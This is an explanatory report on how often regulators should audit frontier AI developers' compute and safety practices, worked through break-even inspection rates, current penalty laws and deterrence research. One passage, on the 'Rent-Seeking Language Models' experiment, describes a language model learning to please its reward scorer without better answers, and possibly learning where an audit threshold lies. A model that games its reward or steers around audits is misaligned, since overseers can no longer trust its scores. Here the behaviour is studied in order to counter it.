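# How often to inspect: inspection rates, deterrence and compliance in compute and safety audits of frontier AI

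## What an inspection rate is and what frontier AI audits examine

An inspection rate is the probability that a given firm, site, chip, training run or record is examined in a given period. Any authority that cannot check everything has to choose a rate, as tax offices, pollution agencies and arms-control inspectorates have done for decades. The same choice now arises in inspecting frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A high rate takes up inspectors' time and slows developers down, but a low rate may not change developers' conduct.

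Suppose a regulator has two inspectors and five developers to watch. Before releasing a new version of a model, a developer must test how far that version could help someone carry out a cyberattack. A proper test costs about $2 million in staff time, computing and delay, and nobody outside the company can tell from the released product whether the test took place. Each developer releases 20 versions a year, so together they owe 100 tests. The two inspectors can go through 20 test files a year with any care. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way with real ones.)

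### The quantities and their symbols

The inspection rate, r, is 20 files out of 100, or 0.2. Opening a file does not guarantee that the inspectors will see what is wrong with it. Some skipped tests leave an obvious hole; others hide behind results copied from an earlier version. Detection power, d, is the probability that an inspection finds a violation that is present in what it examines. Say it is 0.6. The overall detection probability, p, is the probability that a given violation comes to light in the period, and where inspection is the only way for that to happen,

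p = r × d = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

A developer that skips one test therefore has a 12 percent chance of being caught. Better inspectors would raise p, but even perfect detection power could not raise it above 0.2, because the inspectors never open the other 80 files.

The decision also depends on two sums of money. The gain, g, is what the violator earns or saves by violating, which here is the $2 million plus whatever an earlier release brings in. The penalty, F, is what the violator loses if the regulator catches it, including any fine, lost contracts and delayed products. Compliance means doing what the rule, or the developer's own binding commitment, requires. Real values of g are hard to find, but there are signs that they are large. OpenAI said that tighter security for testing and training its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI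 asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI chose to bear these costs, but a company that quietly did without such safeguards would avoid them.

The chance of detecting a violation grows with repeated inspections. In another invented case, an audit covers 8 of a firm's 20 controls (the safeguards and procedures it has to maintain) with a detection power of 0.8. One audit gives p = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and three yearly audits give 1 − (1 − 0.32)³, or about 0.69. The 0.69 figure holds only if the auditors draw a fresh sample each year. If they check the same eight controls every time, they will never detect a violation among the other twelve.

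Inspection is also seldom the only way to discover a violation. An employee may talk, or an accident may expose the missing test. If sources like these would reveal a violation with probability w, independently of any inspection, then p = 1 − (1 − rd)(1 − w). With w at 0.3, the 12 percent in the example becomes about 38 percent. Journalists, rivals and campaigners watch the leading AI companies closely, so w may well exceed rd for a conspicuous violation, but it could be close to zero for a skipped test that leaves no outward trace.

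### Deterrence, correction and information

Inspections can do good in different ways, and the rate matters differently for each.

Deterrence is a change in behaviour caused by what an inspection might find. It takes effect before any inspector arrives and can affect even the 80 files that nobody will open. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, that developers who expect an outside review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. They present this as a plausible effect and cite no measurement of it.

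Correction happens when an inspector finds a fault and the developer fixes it. It needs no penalty, and the fault may be an honest mistake. There is some direct evidence of correction in AI. Brundage and colleagues point to pre-release testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then dealt with before release. But correction is mostly limited to the files inspected. In the example, the inspectors can expect to correct 12 percent of the faulty files, and to double that with the same detection power they must open twice as many files. Someone must also make sure that the developer fixes the fault. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company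 Behavior* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

Information is what the regulator learns from inspections, whether or not anyone changes anything as a result. Gathering it is a main purpose of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, with companies disclosing their practices and government bodies verifying the disclosures. Low inspection rates can serve this purpose rather well. If inspectors choose 20 of the 100 files at random and find five bad ones, they can infer that about a quarter of all the files are bad, though the true share could easily be 15 or 35 percent.

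These purposes can conflict. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to work with the companies they audit and to let them repair faults before any results come out. This helps correction but shrinks F. A developer loses little by skipping a test if it may still run the test after an auditor notices. Improvement after a visit may be correction alone, so evidence of deterrence has to come from conduct that no inspector had yet examined.

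### Compute audits and safety audits

A compute audit is a check of where AI chips are, who controls them and what they are running. The usual starting point is a declaration, in which the owner or user of a large group of chips (a cluster) reports what it has and what it does with it. The auditor then checks whether the declaration is accurate and complete. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate four ways to break the rules under such a system:

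- A developer may make a false declaration, for instance by reporting a training run that differs from the one it carried out.
- It may declare its activity honestly although the activity breaks a rule, and hope that nobody notices the missing approval.
- It may use a declared cluster for work that it does not declare.
- It may have a whole cluster that it has never declared.

Each of the four violations calls for a different kind of inspection. Re-running part of a declared training run could expose a false account of it, but would not find an unregistered building full of chips. Baker and colleagues conclude that overall detection is only about as strong as the weakest check, since a calculating violator will take the route where it is least likely to be caught. If an auditor would detect three of the violations nine times in ten and an undeclared cluster one time in ten, the effective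 p is nearer 0.1 than 0.9. They allow for exceptions, since the least visible route may also be the most expensive, and a violator might spread small violations across several routes. Their analysis concerns agreements between states and covers only very large uses of computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months, but the four-way division applies equally well to a private company under a national regulator.

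A safety audit is an independent check of a developer's safety and security claims, tests and practices. The auditor may verify a particular statement ("we ran this test on this model before release") or evaluate the company's conduct against an outside standard. Violations include skipping a required test, reporting only the favourable results, releasing a system whose safeguards differ from those on the version tested, and protecting model files less well than the company claims. Safety audits overlap with compute audits. Brundage and colleagues want safety auditors to examine computing hardware as well as models and governance, partly because an unexplained gap in a company's computing records may point to a model that the auditors do not know about and so cannot check for testing.

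What counts as a violation is harder to settle in a safety audit, because it depends so much on how the commitment is worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required for models posing a high cybersecurity risk. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only where high cyber risk was combined with an ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The article reports no official finding. The case resembles the invented one in that a developer allegedly left out a costly precaution before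 a release, but the accusation came from outside rather than from an inspection, and the dispute was as much about what the rule meant as about what the company had done. Until someone settles such a question, detection power has no clear value, because two inspectors with identical evidence could disagree about whether a violation had occurred.

### Which firms, and what within a firm

A tax authority receives millions of returns and leaves most of them unexamined, so its inspection rate is the share of taxpayers it audits. Frontier AI has very few companies to inspect. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ elementary calculations, a class that Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes as narrow. When Brundage and colleagues compare company safety policies,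 they give seven firms as examples: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They also estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a moderately thorough audit lasting some months might cost $1 million or more. At that price, auditing all seven every year would cost $7 million or more. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which SB 53 requires a published safety framework, one such audit would cost about 0.2 percent of revenue.

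Auditing every firm every year is thus affordable, and lawmakers are moving toward it. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to WSGR Data Advisor. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have outside evaluators regularly review each developer it covers. The firm-level inspection rate, r, would then be 1.

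In the example, the two inspectors can visit all five developers and open four files at each, yet the rate for any one test file is still 0.2. Real companies have far more to examine. Brundage and colleagues list saved intermediate versions of models, research models that are never released, previews for partners, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can correctly find the flagship product in good order and miss a riskier system elsewhere. The moderately thorough audit that Brundage and colleagues describe samples logs and re-runs some of the company's own tests, and they state that it cannot detect problems in the parts it does not sample. Because there are so few frontier developers, the rate that matters is usually the share of chips, training runs, records and claims that auditors examine once they are inside.

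The chance of catching a violation by inspecting a given share of files depends on how widespread the violation is. A developer that skips one of its 20 tests runs the 12 percent risk of detection already calculated. If it skips all 20, inspectors will open four bad files, and if they have an independent 60 percent chance of detecting the violation in each, the risk rises to 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97 percent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to checks on whether a developer's staff still understand the research that AI systems do for them. If staff would fail a quarter of all such checks, 17 checks give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail only 1 percent, the chance drops to about 16 percent. Modest sampling is therefore much better at catching repeated violations than single ones, which is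 a problem for frontier AI because one untested model or one hidden training run may do the harm.

How soon an inspection inside a firm takes place also matters. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models, filters and settings. Suppose a developer switches off a safeguard for two weeks and keeps no record of it. An auditor who examines the live system on one randomly chosen day a year has about a 4 percent chance of catching the two weeks when the safeguard is off, even though the firm is audited every year. Reliable logs would let the auditor look back over the whole year, but a finding that arrives eleven months after a dangerous release comes too late to prevent the damage.

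Mandatory audits of frontier developers are too new to show how companies respond, so the evidence has to come from older fields, where r usually means the share of parties inspected. The comparison is imperfect because a taxpayer who isn't selected never meets an inspector, whereas a developer with four of its 20 files under review has an inspector on site who can ask for the other 16 as soon as one looks wrong. A within-firm rate of 20 percent might therefore deter a developer more than a one-in-five chance of a tax audit deters a taxpayer. It might also deter less, if the developer knows which files the inspectors tend to choose. A regulator with two inspectors needs to know whether a low rate deters little, in proportion to its size, or more than proportionally.

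## Calculating the rate at which a violation stops paying

The simplest way to test whether an inspection rate is too low is to assume that the developer weighs profit against loss. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) took this approach to crime in general, assuming that an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the probability of detection and the size of the punishment. A regulator can use the same reasoning to calculate a break-even rate, which is the lowest inspection rate at which the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. For some violations, no rate is high enough to achieve this. Real companies will not all switch from violating to complying at the break-even rate, but a rate far below it needs some other justification.

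### Deriving the break-even rate

Take a developer that gains g by skipping a required test. If nobody finds out, it keeps g. If the regulator finds out, the developer still keeps g but loses F. Detection has probability p, so the expected profit from the violation is

(1 − p) × g + p × (g − F) = g − pF.

A developer that cares only about expected money complies when this comes to zero or less, that is, when pF ≥ g. Where inspection is the only way for the violation to come to light, p equals rd and the condition becomes

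r ≥ g / (dF).

In the earlier example, where p is 0.12 and skipping a test is worth $2 million, the penalty has to be at least $2 million divided by 0.12, or about $16.7 million. If the penalty were only $5 million, p would have to be 0.4. At a detection power of 0.6, inspectors would then have to open 67 of the 100 files a year. If each inspector can open ten files a year, the regulator would need seven inspectors instead of two.

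Since r is a probability, it cannot exceed 1. If g is larger than dF, the violation stays profitable even if inspectors check every file, and the regulator has to raise the penalty, improve its inspections or take away the gain.

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo modelled a case where detection does take away the gain in *Income Tax Evasion* (1972). A taxpayer who hides a dollar of income saves the tax on it, at a rate t. If an audit uncovers the dollar, the taxpayer pays a higher rate, π, which covers both the tax due and a fine. Hiding the first dollar is worthwhile only if t is greater than pπ, so the taxpayer declares everything when p ≥ t/π. In the symbols used here, the tax saved is g and the payment after an audit is g + F, which gives

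p ≥ g / (g + F).

With a 30 percent tax and a fine of half the unpaid amount, p would have to be two-thirds for evasion to stop paying. Tax offices audit a much smaller share of returns and still collect most of what people owe, so compliance does not depend on this calculation alone.

A tax office can recover the whole gain because the gain is a sum of unpaid tax. Much of an AI developer's gain is time, which is harder to recover. A regulator that discovers in November that a company skipped a test in March can order the test, but the company may well keep the customers who signed up in between. If detection removes only a share s of the gain, the condition is p ≥ g / (sg + F). No value of p can satisfy this unless F is at least the part of the gain the developer keeps.

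A detected violation may not lead to a penalty, because the case may end in a warning, a settlement or a loss in court. If a detected violation results in a penalty with probability q, the break-even rate rises to g / (dqF), so a regulator that wins half its cases has to inspect twice as often as one that wins them all.

### What current law supplies

Four laws now fix some of these quantities for frontier developers. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which gives the text of the AI Act as of 27 July 2026, sets out the EU's fines for providers of general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots). AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the Californian law. The penalty section of New York's RAISE Act, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB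 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Law | Outside inspection or audit | Maximum fine | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | No frequency in the article; the Commission can seek documents and access to a model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | No audit duty | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
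| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No audit duty | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general; the Department of Financial Services also has enforcement authority |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audit every year from 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State attorney general |

The Illinois audit is the only entry in the table with a fixed frequency. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first of its kind, with no equivalent in California or New York. Those two states rely on developers' reports about themselves. California requires a large developer to review its own safety framework at least once a year. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months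 or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Nobody outside the company has to check either document. The r required by statute is therefore zero in California and New York, though a developer may volunteer for an audit.

California's law does more to raise w, the chance that a violation comes to light without an inspection. SB 53 forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a violation. WSGR Data Advisor notes that those employees can also sue over retaliation themselves and recover their lawyers' fees.

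In Illinois, r for the firm will be 1, but p could still be low. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, and must report material departures from the developer's obligations and assess its internal controls. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not specify how many tests, logs or training runs the auditor must examine, and leaves this to generally accepted auditing standards. The attorney general receives a redacted copy of the report, and would have to bring a civil action before the developer paid anything for what the auditor found.

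Skipping the audit altogether is also a violation. The developer has to publish a summary and send the state a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it, so a missing audit is easy to notice and p is close to 1. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderately thorough audit at $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped the audit could roughly break even the first time. Each later violation could cost up to $3 million, which makes skipping audits repeatedly less attractive.

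Legislators in two states considered much larger fines. SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was before the legislature, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut both maximum fines to a tenth of their original size. Before the change, a first violation could have cost a developer up to $10 million, and each later one up to $30 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and describes the Department of Financial Services' rulemaking power as broad. Future rules could therefore add duties in New York, but the maximum fines are set by statute.

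The European maximum differs in kind from the others because it grows with the company. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The amount must reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. Three percent is therefore the most a company could pay, and probably well above what it should expect to pay.

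### A $20 million violation

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover can gain $20 million by skipping a set of safety tests, and assume for now that a fine is the only penalty. The table gives the detection probability and inspection rate at which skipping the tests would stop being profitable. The $60 million row is for a European fine set at a tenth of the maximum.

| Fine | p needed if the developer keeps the gain | r needed when d = 0.2 | r needed when d = 0.6 | p needed if detection removes the gain |
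|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | impossible | impossible | impossible | 95% |
| $3 million | impossible | impossible | impossible | 87% |
| $60 million | 33% | impossible | 56% | 25% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 17% | 5.6% | 3.2% |

With a $1 million maximum, p would have to be 20, but a probability can't exceed 1. A developer certain of detection would pay the fine and keep $19 million. If California, New York and Illinois each imposed the maximum for a first violation, the developer would still keep $17 million. New York's original $30 million penalty for a repeat violation would have made deterrence possible, at a p of two-thirds.

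The developer might, however, face several fines, because the penalty sections of the three state laws set maximums per violation and do not define how to count violations. A court could treat 20 untested model versions as 20 violations, which would raise the maximum to $20 million in California and as much as $58 million in New York or Illinois. Counting this way strengthens deterrence only if the gain does not multiply too. If each version brought in its own $20 million, the developer would have gained $400 million.

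Deterrence is much easier when the maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover, or $600 million. The required p is then about 3.3 percent, so even weak inspections with a detection power d of 0.2 need to cover only about one file in six (17 percent). Finding out whether d is really 0.2 is a separate, hard problem. The regulator would not need to inspect at all for a violation that employees or journalists would reveal one time in 20, but it would need the 17 percent rate for a skipped test that only an inspector would find.

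The 17 percent inspection rate assumes that every detected violation brings an immediate fine at the maximum. If only half of detected violations end in a fine, the required rate rises to 33 percent. A company that discounts future money at 15 percent a year would value a $600 million fine four years away at about $343 million today, and that delay alone raises the required rate to 29 percent. With both changes, inspectors need to examine 58 percent of the files. If the fine is only a tenth of the maximum, inspectors with a detection power of 0.2 could open every file and the violation would still pay.

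A gain of $20 million may also be too low. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover takes in about $55 million a day. If a new model raises revenue by 5 percent, releasing it a week early brings in about $19 million, close to the $20 million in the example. Releasing it three months early brings in about $250 million. Against a $600 million fine, p would then have to be about 42 percent, which inspectors who detect only one violation in five cannot achieve. The regulator should therefore estimate g from the delay that a violation avoids, since the cost of the skipped test may be only a small part of g.

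### Losses beyond the fine

The statutes limit only the fine. The other losses in F could be much larger, and they are much harder to predict because no court or legislature sets them.

Losing access to a market is the most direct of these losses. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a quarter of the example company's turnover came from the EU, a three-month withdrawal of all its models would cost it $1.25 billion in sales, more than twice the maximum fine. A withdrawal also removes part of the gain, because the developer stops earning money from the early release. But it would hurt the businesses and public bodies that depend on the models, so a developer might reasonably doubt that the Commission would go through with it over a skipped test.

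Damage to the company's reputation could add enough to the state maximum fines to deter a violation. At the two inspectors' p of 0.12, deterring a $20 million violation takes a total penalty of about $167 million. With a $1 million fine, the other $166 million would have to come from lost business. That is about 0.8 percent of the company's annual revenue, so losing a small share of its customers would be enough, provided customers hear about the violation and care about it. The Illinois publication duty helps them hear about it, subject to redactions for trade secrets and security. Buyers who mainly want the most capable model may not care much about a missing test file.

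A company is liable for damages when its product causes harm, whether or not an inspector ever visited. New York and Illinois bar private lawsuits based on their AI safety laws, but the Illinois Act leaves other legal remedies in place, so an injured person could still sue under ordinary law. If h is the probability that the violation leads to a harm the company must pay for, and D is the damages, the condition for compliance is roughly pF + hD ≥ g. SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $1 billion adds $1 million to the expected loss, the same as California's maximum fine would add if it were certain to be imposed. However large the harm, the company cannot pay more than it owns.

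The gain may also be a decisive lead over competitors. Suppose a developer believes that an undeclared training run gives it a 5 percent chance of a market position worth $200 billion. The expected gain is $10 billion. If the developer keeps its lead after detection, a $600 million fine does not deter it at any inspection rate. If the regulator can shut the project down and remove the whole gain, p still has to be 94 percent. Raising the fine tenfold, to $6 billion, lowers the required p only to about 63 percent.

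With stakes like these, p has to mean the probability of detecting the violation before the developer's lead becomes irreversible. An audit in November that uncovers a run completed in March may be too late. The penalty could also shrink, because a government that had come to rely on the leading company might hesitate to punish it. It is uncertain whether any developer could gain such a lead, but a developer's belief that it could is enough to defeat the deterrent. The size of the fine then hardly matters, and the regulator needs inspections that can stop the run.

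### Whether frequency and severity are interchangeable

In Becker's condition, p and F appear only as a product. A 2 percent chance of losing $50 million and a 20 percent chance of losing $5 million both have an expected cost of $1 million, so a violator who cares only about expected money would treat them the same. Inspections use up labour, while a fine moves money from one party to another. The cheapest policy would therefore combine very few inspections with very large fines.

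Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell challenged this recommendation in *The Optimal Tradeoff between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (1979), arguing that most people dislike risk, so a rare and ruinous fine harms them by more than its expected amount. Take a person with $100,000 who faces either a 5 percent chance of a $90,000 fine or a 45 percent chance of a $10,000 fine. The expected fine is $4,500 in both cases. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, a standard assumption about risk aversion, the rare fine is as bad as a certain loss of about $10,900, and the frequent one is as bad as a certain loss of about $4,600. Some people will still break the rule and bear this risk, so society may do better with moderate fines and more inspections.

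This is an argument about welfare, not a reason to think that frequent fines deter better, since a risk-averse person would fear the rare fine more. The argument also applies less to a large listed company, whose shareholders can spread their money across many firms, than to a person who might lose a house.

Experiments have found the opposite of what risk aversion predicts. In *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*, Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021) ran four studies with 816 students and online participants, who repeatedly faced temptations to break a rule. They compared frequent inspections with small fines to rare inspections with large fines, keeping the expected value the same. Participants broke the rule less often when inspections were frequent. The difference was larger among those who had broken it most without enforcement, and it persisted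 when the researchers announced the size of the fine in advance.

Teodorescu and colleagues connect this with how people treat rare events that they learn about from experience. Someone who breaks a rule 20 times with a 2 percent chance of inspection each time has about a two-in-three chance of never being inspected. At 20 percent, the chance is about 1 percent. After a run of unpunished violations, the large fine comes to look irrelevant. This explanation also fits the finding that frequent inspection had the greatest advantage when inspections under the other policy were rarest, and no advantage at moderate inspection probabilities. The experiments therefore support raising a very low inspection rate much more strongly than they support raising a moderate one at the expense of the fine.

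Traffic enforcement shows a similar pattern outside the laboratory. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) used speed-camera records for more than a million cars over several years. After drivers received a ticket, their speeding rate fell by a third and reoffending by 70 percent. Higher fines added little. These results measure how drivers respond to their own ticket, so they leave open how drivers without one respond to a higher rate of enforcement. NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* also concludes, from decades of research on crime, that certainty of punishment matters more than severity, but it concedes that the research on individual offenders is largely inconclusive about whether punishment deters at all.

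The most recent test used language models in training. Developers often train a model by having a second model score its answers and then adjusting the first to score higher. The trained model can learn to please the scorer without giving better answers. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) treated the trained model as a firm and the scorer as its regulator, and called the undeserved part of the score rent. Most answers kept the scorer's score, but some were audited at random. An audited answer instead received the average score from two stronger models, which stood for true quality, minus a fine if the rent exceeded a set tolerance.

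They varied the audit probability and the fine together, keeping their product at 1, and did three training runs for each setting. Two independent judge models then compared the trained model's answers to 300 prompts with the answers it gave before this stage of training.

| Setting | Audit probability | Fine per unit of excess rent | Win rate against the earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | none | 66.6% |
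| Rare, severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Middle | 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| Frequent, mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Every answer audited, no fines | 100% | 0 | 75.7% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in audit probability raised the win rate by 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). If only the expected fine mattered, the win rate would have stayed about the same. Nearly all of the rise came as the audit probability went from 2 to 5 percent. Rare audits still halved the undeserved share of the gain in score, but the judges saw almost no improvement in the answers.

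The way training works is part of the explanation. Each adjustment to the model depends on a batch of scored answers, and a rare, enormous fine produces a score so extreme that a few fined answers dominate the adjustment. The most extreme training signal was −28.7 at a 2 percent audit rate and −7.5 at 20 percent. The rare fines made the training signal noisier, although the expected fine was the same.

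More audits also gave the model more information about true quality, which could have improved its answers without any deterrence. To check this, the researchers tested audits without fines. This raised the win rate by 1.4 points, against 4.3 points for the same audit probability with fines, and they conclude that deterrence accounts for most of the effect. But they ran the check only at a 5 percent audit probability. At 20 percent, the model receives four times as much of this information. If the benefit grew in proportion, it would be 5.6 points, more than the whole 4.8-point improvement at that rate. The growth need not be exactly proportional, but information could account for much more of the result at 20 percent than at 5 percent.

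The same experiment included targeted audits, which checked an answer whenever the ordinary scorer rated it much higher than a scorer built on a different model did. They reached a win rate of 73.1 percent but audited 8.2 percent of answers instead of the intended 5 percent. Per audit, they did about as well as random audits. A small surplus of answers scored just below the audit threshold, possibly because the model had begun to learn where it was, but the difference from random audits was within the margin of error.

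The audited model had about 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is tiny by current standards, and Wang and colleagues make no causal claim about real regulators. Probably a bigger problem in applying the result to a company is that the trained model has no information about the audit probability and cannot plan around it. The model changes only after its answers are scored, which is why noisy scores matter so much. A company's lawyers, by contrast, can read the maximum fine in the statute and estimate the inspection rate before the company breaks any rule.

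Participants in the human experiments made many small choices and learned from each result, whereas a frontier developer makes a few very large ones, with specialist advice and time to think. Such a company might treat frequency and severity as interchangeable after all, as Becker's formula does. But the decision to skip a test may fall to a manager with a release date to meet, who has never seen an enforcement action and would not personally pay the fine. That manager may behave more like the participants. None of these studies observed a large firm choosing between the two kinds of risk.

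The choice between rare large fines and frequent smaller ones exists mainly in Europe, because the maximum fines in American states are too low to deter a $20 million violation, however often it is caught. The Commission could get an expected penalty of $20 million from either a 3.3 percent chance of a $600 million fine or a 33 percent chance of a $60 million one. With the rarer fine, a developer that committed one such violation every year would pay on average once in 30 years, so a manager could spend a whole career there without seeing it fined. Even if seven developers all did so, the industry would see a fine only about once every four years.

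## Estimating how compliance responds as the rate rises

The break-even rate applies to one violation with a known gain. But a regulator deciding whether to hire two more inspectors needs to predict how many more of the 100 required tests developers will run if inspectors open 40 files a year instead of 20. The answer depends on the response curve, which relates the inspection rate to the share of inspected parties that comply. If the curve is flat between 20 and 40 percent, the new inspectors will correct some faults but won't deter any violations.

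### How differing gains shape the curve

More profitable violations take a higher inspection rate to deter. With detection power still at 0.6, a total penalty of $16.7 million just deters a $2 million violation when inspectors open one file in five. At that penalty, each further $1 million of gain raises the break-even rate by 10 percentage points, so a developer that would gain $4 million by skipping a test runs it only once the rate reaches 40 percent.

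Suppose also that developers run tests only because they fear inspection. The table shows how many of 100 tests they would run under four invented distributions of the gain.

| Gain from skipping a test | r = 10% | r = 20% | r = 40% | r = 60% | r = 80% | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from zero to $10 million | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | Proportional |
| Always close to $5 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | Threshold |
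| Most often $4–6 million, less often higher or lower | 5 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 90 | S-shaped |
| Below $1 million for half the tests, above $8 million for a few | 50 | 70 | 80 | 85 | 90 | Early rise, then flat |

Raising the inspection rate from 20 to 40 percent adds 20 tests on the proportional curve, none on the threshold curve, 20 on the S-shaped curve and 10 on the last curve. Raising it again to 60 percent adds 20, 100, 40 and 5, in the same order. A regulator that tried only the first increase could not tell the proportional curve from the S-shaped one. On the threshold curve, it would see no response and might give up just short of the rate at which everyone would comply.

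Frontier developers compete for the same customers, so an early release may be worth about the same to each of them. In that case, compliance would tend to jump at a threshold inspection rate. The gains from skipping tests probably vary far more within one company. Skipping them on a minor update saves a little money, while skipping them on a flagship model could bring in months of extra sales. Compliance would then rise early and flatten, because a low inspection rate would be enough to get routine updates tested but not the most valuable release. A regulator that counted compliant files would overestimate how well its inspections were working.

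Some models assume a threshold. In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), the inspected party breaks the rule only if it expects monitoring to fall below a fixed level. A regulator that could bind itself to a policy would then either monitor just above that level or never monitor, whichever cost less, because anything in between would not deter violations. Regulators often lack the formal power to bind themselves in this way.

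This power matters because a regulator that decides each day whether to inspect has little reason to keep inspecting once all firms comply. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) sets out the standard inspection game, in which neither side can see the other's choice in advance. In the only stable outcome, the inspector inspects with probability g / (d(g + F)), which is the break-even rate when detection removes the gain. The other party still violates some of the time, and more often when inspections are expensive. A rate fixed by law or published in advance avoids this outcome, provided the regulator keeps to it.

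In another model, people in a large population copy whatever conduct they see bringing better results, so compliance moves gradually toward its new level after enforcement changes. A regulator that measured the response after three months could underestimate the full effect.

### Violations that overload enforcement

The discussion so far has assumed that each developer's risk of punishment is independent of what the others do, but enforcement capacity is limited, so each additional violation can lower the risk for the rest. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, a study of crime control, calls this swamping. Frequent offending spreads punishment thinly, which keeps offending frequent. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, argue that the same rules and resources can therefore support either a high or a low rate of violation, and that a higher probability of punishment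 can tip the system from the high rate to the low one.

Kleiman gives a two-person example in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009). Al and Bob can each pay $10 to comply or risk a $15 penalty, and the authority can punish only one violation per round. A lone violator is certain to pay $15, so complying is cheaper. If both violate, each has an even chance of being punished and expects to lose $7.50, so violating is cheaper. Each therefore does best by doing what the other does. If the authority could punish two violations per round, both would comply and it would punish nobody.

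The same thing could happen to a regulator of five developers. Suppose each developer can gain $2 million by skipping a test, the regulator detects each skipped test with probability 0.5, and its lawyers can bring only one case a year, which ends in a $10 million penalty. A lone violator expects to lose $5 million, so a developer that expects the others to comply will comply too. If all five violate, the lawyers choose at random among the detected cases, and each developer's chance of paying the penalty drops to about 19 percent. Its expected loss is then $1.94 million, slightly less than the gain, so all five keep skipping the test. But if one of them stopped, the other four would each expect to lose $2.34 million, which is more than the gain, and would do better to stop as well.

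More inspection would not break this pattern. Even if the regulator detected all five violations, each developer would have a one-in-five chance of a $10 million penalty, so the expected loss of $2 million would only equal the gain. Bringing a second case each year would work, because it would raise the expected loss to about $3.6 million. Once all five developers complied, the lawyers would have no cases to bring. The regulator can also announce whom it will punish first, which only requires scheduling. So if compliance does not rise with more inspections, the regulator may be short of people to act on the findings rather than short of inspectors.

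These results come from theory. Kleiman and Kilmer used game theory and computer simulation, according to the abstract in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009). *Modeling the Underlying Dynamics of the Spread of Crime* also derives a tipping point between low-crime and high-crime states from mathematical models, and cautions that such models produce no empirical findings. It is uncertain whether five frontier developers could swamp a regulator. They are few, but each can commit many violations and afford to contest every case.

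### Evasion and congested review

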